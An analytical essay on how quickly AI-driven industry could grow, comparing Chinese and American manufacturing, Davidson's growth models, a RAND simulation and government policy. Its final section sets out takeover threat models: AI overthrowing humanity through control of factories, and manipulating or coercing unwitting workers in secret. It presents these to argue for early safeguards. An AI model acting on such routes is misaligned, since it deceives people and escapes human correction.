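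Gross output counts a sheet of steel when the mill sells it and again when it leaves a car plant as part of a door. Value added avoids this double counting and is the better measure of size, but in dollars it changes with prices and exchange rates. China's dollar figure was higher in 2021 than in 2024, which probably doesn't mean its factories made less in 2024.

The table shows how long a lead each ratio gives China if both countries grow at the same speed.

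| Doubling time of industry | Lead if China is 1.6 times as large | Lead if China is 2.9 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 1 year | 8 months | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 1.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 7.3 years (10% a year) | 4.9 years | 11 years |

An earlier start could cancel this lead. If better AI let American firms begin multiplying robots six months before Chinese firms could, whether they caught up by the time China started would depend on how fast industry doubled. Using the ratio of 1.6, it would have to double in less than nine months. Using 2.9, it would have to double in less than four. If it doubled once a year, as Binder estimates for today's production methods, China would still be ahead.

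China's lead in humanoid robots is much longer. By IDC's count, Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, about 19 times as many as everyone else combined. That is a lead of more than four doublings, or about two years with shipments doubling every six months.

### What the totals leave out

A shirt factory counts towards manufacturing value added but is of little use for making robots. China has nearly 28% of all manufacturing, and ITIF's *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026) gives it a slightly smaller share of advanced industries. An index compiled by the Chinese Academy of Engineering and other agencies also places China only in the second tier of manufacturing powers, level with Germany and Japan (reported by CGTN, 2025). Total value added may therefore overstate China's lead in the most demanding kinds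 of production.

Machine tools matter far more than their share of output suggests. A rapidly growing economy would need far more machinery than today's, so a country with many toolmakers could start expanding sooner than others with similar total output. Access to scarce parts and equipment matters too. China makes nearly all the world's rare-earth magnets and can restrict their export, but its chipmakers can't equip a leading-edge plant without ASML's lithography machines. Spare electricity would also help, because power generation is slow to expand.

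Building factories faster raises the growth rate, so the advantage accumulates. Suppose two countries would grow at a rate of 0.79 a year without construction delays, but one builds a factory in nine months and the other takes two years. If the average delay is half the construction time, as Binder assumes for structures, their growth rates fall to about 0.62 and 0.49. After five years, the faster builder has gained as much as if it had started with twice as many factories. Chinese builders already take roughly nine months, and most Western ones take roughly two years. But part of the Western delay comes from permits, which governments could speed up.

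### Whether the leader in AI could out-build everyone

Davidson asks whether a single country could outgrow all the others in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He begins with the idea that growth would accelerate, because a larger economy could build more AI and robots, which would then improve its technology. In his simplest model a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so its output after *t* years is:

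*Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the country's starting output and *k* sets the pace of growth. A country that starts out 1.6 times as large as its rival has a growth rate 1.6 times as high. Once its output has doubled, it is 2.2 times as large as the rival, and after three doublings it is 5.8 times as large. If growth accelerated in this way, existing capacity would be worth more than the table suggests.

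Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could together outgrow it by trading among themselves. Davidson concludes that to prevent that, a country would need more than half of world output and would have to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks AI could give the United States that share, since Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He is much less sure that any government could stop the copying, because its own companies would want to sell robots and AI services abroad.

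One critic, presumably Kokotajlo since he refers to the scenario *AI 2027* as his own guess, argues in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that a far smaller base would be enough. He thinks even a country the size of Israel could outgrow everyone else if it had superintelligence well before its rivals and nobody attacked or blockaded it. It could sell software, drugs and films abroad and spend the money on minerals, labour and better factories. Foreign engineers might take months to copy one of its robots, and by then the design would be obsolete.

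Davidson replied that other countries would have capable AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as invention. He conceded that AI six months behind might be too weak to keep up while the leader's AI was improving rapidly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the AI gap would be and how long it would last.

The small base is a serious obstacle unless industry doubles extremely fast. Davidson considers an AI company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The company would pass $400 trillion within nine months if its capital doubled every month, but would need nearly nine years if it doubled every year, even if nobody else built anything. Davidson initially thought monthly doublings unlikely so soon after AGI. After reading the comments, he found them more plausible, but he would still bet against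 a company achieving them.

Existing suppliers would also have bargaining power. Davidson suggests that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the leader's rival instead. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence could get around this by buying the company, stealing its data or paying its suppliers to switch sides. But ASML's factories are equipped with many years' worth of its suppliers' output, so Davidson expects that replacing them would still take many months. He seems right, at least for machines as complex as ASML's, and a delay of that length would matter a great deal if the leader were only six months ahead.

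*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulated a contest between two economic blocs, one with a head start of 3 to 24 months. The early lead faded in about 20% of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In about 96% of those runs, AI kept improving itself.

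Those percentages aren't probabilities. Sytsma chose the strength of self-improvement at random from a range, and nearly two-thirds of the values in that range make a lead in technology widen by itself. The large gaps therefore partly reflect the choice of range. The simulated leader also starts ahead in both hardware and AI, so we can learn little from the model about a contest between a country with better AI and one with more factories.

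### Losing the AI race and leading in production

Davidson and MacAskill discuss that contest on Forethought's podcast, including whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance first. Davidson's essay gives one reason factories could matter more than the lead in AI. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's workers and factories would be in other countries. American AI might direct German workers in German factories to make robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany.

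It is less clear who would profit. If several AI companies competed for customers, the factories' owners might keep most of the gains, whereas a single AI company could charge monopoly prices. One commenter doubted that superintelligent systems would compete, since they might be clever enough to coordinate their prices. Davidson points out that the German government could still tax factories in Germany.

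China's position differs from Germany's because the United States might refuse to sell it the best AI, and it would then have to rely on its own. If Chinese AI were good enough to run factories and industrial capacity doubled every year, China's larger manufacturing base could make up for an AI lag of a few months, but probably not one of several years.

Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether authoritarian states have a structural advantage. Such states can clear land, override objections to new factories, and hold down consumption to free more output for investment. In Binder's model of the transition, with a half-year construction lag, electricity first doubles just over a year sooner if the economy reinvests everything beyond today's consumption instead of 30% of output.

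The Second World War is some evidence against authoritarian governments having a large advantage in mobilising industry. American tank production grew much faster than Soviet production, although the Soviet Union started with a larger tank industry and was fighting on its own territory. Democracies can evidently mobilise quickly in a war. An authoritarian government's advantage would probably be greatest before any emergency, while voters in democracies still saw no reason to accept higher prices and new factories nearby.

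### Competition and state power

Binder's argument that competition would defeat a national ban on robots also applies to an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would have to keep robots and AI out of every other country, and each would always be tempted to break the agreement.

This is less convincing while a few suppliers control essential parts. Countries that make lithography machines, magnets and advanced chips could jointly withhold them, and Kokotajlo's own scenario depends on nobody imposing an effective blockade. A determined country could eventually make these parts itself, so withholding them might delay it by years rather than stop it permanently.

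Binder also expects automated production to change military power. A country could make shells and drones without defence workers and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A country with a small population and a large automated industry could then field more firepower than a much more populous country without such an industry.

Nuclear weapons are the best objection to equating industrial size with military dominance. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead would eventually develop technology that could destroy its rivals' ability to strike back. That is possible, but it would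 take new inventions, not just more factories making today's weapons.

Automation could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. Binder argues that rulers have had to give people some say because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by automated factories would need neither, and could ignore its people as the rulers of many oil-rich states do. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar danger, in which AGI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as extreme and unlikely.

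Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions can survive a government's financial independence. Citizens would also have some time to strengthen them. Binder expects more people to work in factories during the first years of the boom, when governments would need workers more than they do now.

### What governments are doing

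The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. It says the administration is pursuing American dominance through faster innovation, new infrastructure, deregulation and technology exports. Technology exports may conflict with leading in production because, if Davidson is right, American AI sold abroad would help foreign factories make robots.

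Federal support for manufacturing is small compared with the industry. The National Academies say the United States has no coordinated framework for aligning industry and government, and that federal manufacturing programmes lack resources as a result. One of these programmes, a network of research institutes called Manufacturing USA, received $160.4 million in base federal funding in fiscal year 2023 (Manufacturing USA, 2026). That is about $1 for every $18,000 of value American manufacturers add in a year.

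China's government is more directly involved in the robot industry. Its data centres are early customers for humanoids, and China updated its standards for reducers in 2026. It also has a programme of manufacturing innovation centres. NIST (2025) compares this programme with American and German ones and follows it through China's 14th Five-Year Plan.

Whether such policies are worthwhile depends partly on how fast industry will grow. Adding 10% to a country's factories is equivalent to a year of growth if industry grows by 10% a year, but only seven weeks of growth if it doubles every year. Broad subsidies to bring factories home are therefore a much better investment if growth stays slow. Restricting chip exports to stay ahead in AI is more valuable if growth is fast, because a six-month head start means 41% more output if industry doubles every year, but only 5% more if it grows by 10%.

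Removing bottlenecks is useful in both cases. More power stations, gearbox factories and toolmakers would help ordinary manufacturers now, and could save a year or more at the start of a robot boom. So would faster permits and a second source of magnets. Refitting car plants for humanoids before anyone has a robot worth mass-producing is much riskier, since the plants might stand idle for years or need refitting again for a different design.

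### Why the pace matters for AI risk

Davidson and Hadshar point out in a paper for Forethought that a faster industrial explosion could allow AI to overthrow humanity sooner, because many ways of doing so depend on AI controlling new robots and factories. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that if AI systems killed everyone before they could run their own power stations and chip plants, they would soon shut down. Slow industrial growth would prolong AI's dependence on people and give them more time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour.

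However, AI systems' dependence on people is only partial protection. Cotra notes that AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into building what the systems need, perhaps in secret. They might also take control of the world while people still do essential physical work. Most of those people wouldn't need to be part of a plot. Power-station staff who received their usual wages, for example, would probably keep the electricity on without knowing who was ultimately in charge.

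This would be easier with AI that directs workers through phones and earpieces, which Davidson and Hadshar expect before capable robots. Millions of people might already be following its instructions every day, and few could see what their tasks accomplished together. Cotra therefore argues against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. She suggests watching for earlier signs, since an AI that tried to take over while it still needed people would have to take steps to become less dependent on them.
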